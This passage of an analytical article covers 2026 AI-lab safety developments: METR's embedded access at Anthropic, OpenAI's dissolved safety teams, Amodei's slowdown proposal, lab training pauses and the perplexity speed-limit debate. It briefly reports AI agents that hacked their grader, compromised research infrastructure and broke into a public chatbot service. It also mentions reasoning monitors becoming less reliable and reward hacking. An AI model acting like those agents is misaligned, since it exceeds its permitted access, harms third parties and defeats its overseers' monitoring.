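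By mid-October, six METR staff also had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The labs also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason not to upset them.

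METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier gave outsiders an estimate that only a lab could have made before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but admitted that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be right, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the estimate. The project began earlier in the year, so it was not a response to the resignations of August and September.

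Evaluators can't slow a lab down by themselves, but they can tell one lab whether another is keeping its promises. That could matter a lot if the labs race mainly because they distrust each other. Evaluators who hold several labs' secrets would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

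Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which labs automate their own research while the United States and China race. Steven Adler co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, according to Fortune (2026). Groups like these affect the race only by changing what governments, the public and the labs expect. A vivid account of a race could persuade officials to negotiate, or convince them that their country has to win.

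Other people have left OpenAI to start new labs, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021 and Ilya Sutskever did later. They probably speed up the race more than people who go to METR or a think tank, because each new lab is another competitor, even when its founders mean well.

### The teams left behind

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and broke up Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team five months later, as he was leaving the company. Brundage wrote at the time that some of the team's projects would go to Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026.

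When Sam Altman announced in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI στρέφει την προσοχή του στην Τεχνητή «υπερ-νοημοσύνη»* reported that the company had closed teams working on the safety of such systems, and that several of the researchers who left had blamed its growing commercial ambitions. Altman answered critics by pointing to OpenAI's track record.

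Leike and Brundage may have hastened the end of their teams by leaving, since a company can more easily break up a group that has lost its leader. If so, their resignations harmed the colleagues who stayed. But OpenAI closed Achiam's team while he was still there, so keeping a leader doesn't guarantee that a team survives.

Closing a team also doesn't end all its work. By September 2026 OpenAI was using 20% extra computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It had once promised Leike's team a similar 20%, but for working out how to control a superintelligence, which is a different job from monitoring today's models. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading its models' written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. OpenAI then fired three of its safety researchers that autumn.

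Anthropic's safety staff grew after Benton and Coxon left. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If "dozens" means about 50, that is roughly 3% of the company and far more people than have ever left Anthropic with a public warning. Engineers new to safety work can't immediately replace someone like Benton, who led a safety research team, but the company has shown it can add safety staff faster than it loses them to resignations.

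### What the chief executives said

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

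Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face alarmed him. Those agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He argued that more capable agents that were no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage.

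His essay proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which he thought would need government help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

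Amodei also wants any slowdown to preserve America's lead, and he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but a hotline is far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

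Several of Amodei's rivals backed him within a day or so. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that labs review one another's models before release, Business Standard reported. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, as International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted, so he had a commercial reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details "need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He linked the essay to his own July proposal for an industry body that would test models before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported Amodei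 in writing, according to Kleine Zeitung.

Of these four, only Altman is reported to have promised anything new. The others gave up nothing by agreeing and could expect to benefit if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work that summer. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August the company said its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. By 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, possibly in the run it had put on hold.

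OpenAI's own figures show that such a restriction can have little effect on a company's overall pace. In August it moved Astra into more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web reported that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week but rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the company's computing power, and the total fell by about 2%.

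In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, linked the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task. The pause appears to have been a response to the models' behavior, though the month's publicity may also have made OpenAI more cautious.

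Anthropic moved pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January and says no incident caused the delay. Amodei said the company would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. Anthropic is also training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay.

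The delay is small compared with the speed METR measured. If Anthropic moved twice as fast as last year but made no progress for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress.

| Lab | When | What it did | Main limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks | It applied to only some models | The Next Web |
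| OpenAI | September 2026 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | It disclosed few details | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Gave METR staff access much like an employee's | Model architecture is off limits | CNA |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Published a measure of its pretraining progress | Outsiders can't verify it | InfoCom |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks | Smaller experiments continue | UA.News |
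| Anthropic | December 2026 | Published the same kind of measure for Claude | It argues that the measure is inadequate | IT之家 |

Both companies now want common rules, but they disagree about what the rules should limit and who should enforce them. Amodei wants a federal law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. The law would also let a regulator ban models that are too dangerous, require embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and labs could raise those limits as safety methods improved. They did not say how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

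### The argument over a speed limit

OpenAI proposes to base its limits mainly on perplexity, the text-prediction measure it published in November. A pretrained model can give a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Testers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions.

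OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, where lower is better, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. OpenAI says that at about 0.76 its models began consistently solving mathematics problems that had long been open. Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit, which labs would cross only after meeting a set standard. OpenAI thinks the standard should be based on whether people can still monitor the models.

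Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his objection that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored around 0.904 and o3 scored 0.902, but they reached 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, where higher is better. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity score of 0.876 but reached only 137 on the index. A limit of 0.88 would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

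Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the labs design rewards badly, models can learn to chase the score instead of doing what people want. He would combine several checks, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. A threshold based on computing power can therefore also miss very capable models.

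Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between labs, as Pachocki admits, because labs train on different data and split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. He still thought the measure was highly useful. Perplexity probably works better as one warning sign among several than as the only limit.

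Zarkesh called OpenAI's disclosure an olive branch. Anthropic has now responded with its own figures, but neither company has agreed to the other's rules.

### Would the labs have done this anyway?

Both companies had been talking about slowing down for months before Coxon resigned. In June Altman called for an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed", and Anthropic said it would be wise to have the option of a pause, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. On 2 September Fortune reported that Anthropic had promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would help with pacing. In his essay, published on 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards.

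NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Altman said on 12 September that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development* reported that OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. That news came out only two days after Coxon's thread, so the company had probably been working on the question already.

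Amodei would therefore probably have written an essay on pacing without Coxon, and the two reasons he gave for changing his mind concerned AI systems, not resignations. But the thread may have affected when he published it and how others received it. Pachocki had made much the same case in an essay six days earlier. Altman shared it and called it important, but it doesn't appear to have prompted the heads of rival labs to respond publicly, as Amodei's did. Coxon's thread came between the two essays, and Alberto thought it had prepared the audience for Amodei's. However, Amodei runs his company and was offering to do something specific, which would have attracted more attention whenever he published.

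There is less evidence that Coxon influenced what the labs did later. OpenAI's September pause followed incidents, and Anthropic announced its delay almost twelve weeks after the thread, following months of work with METR. Kokotajlo had a more visible effect in 2024 because the exit terms he refused to sign were a single rule that OpenAI could easily drop, whereas Coxon was asking the labs to slow down.
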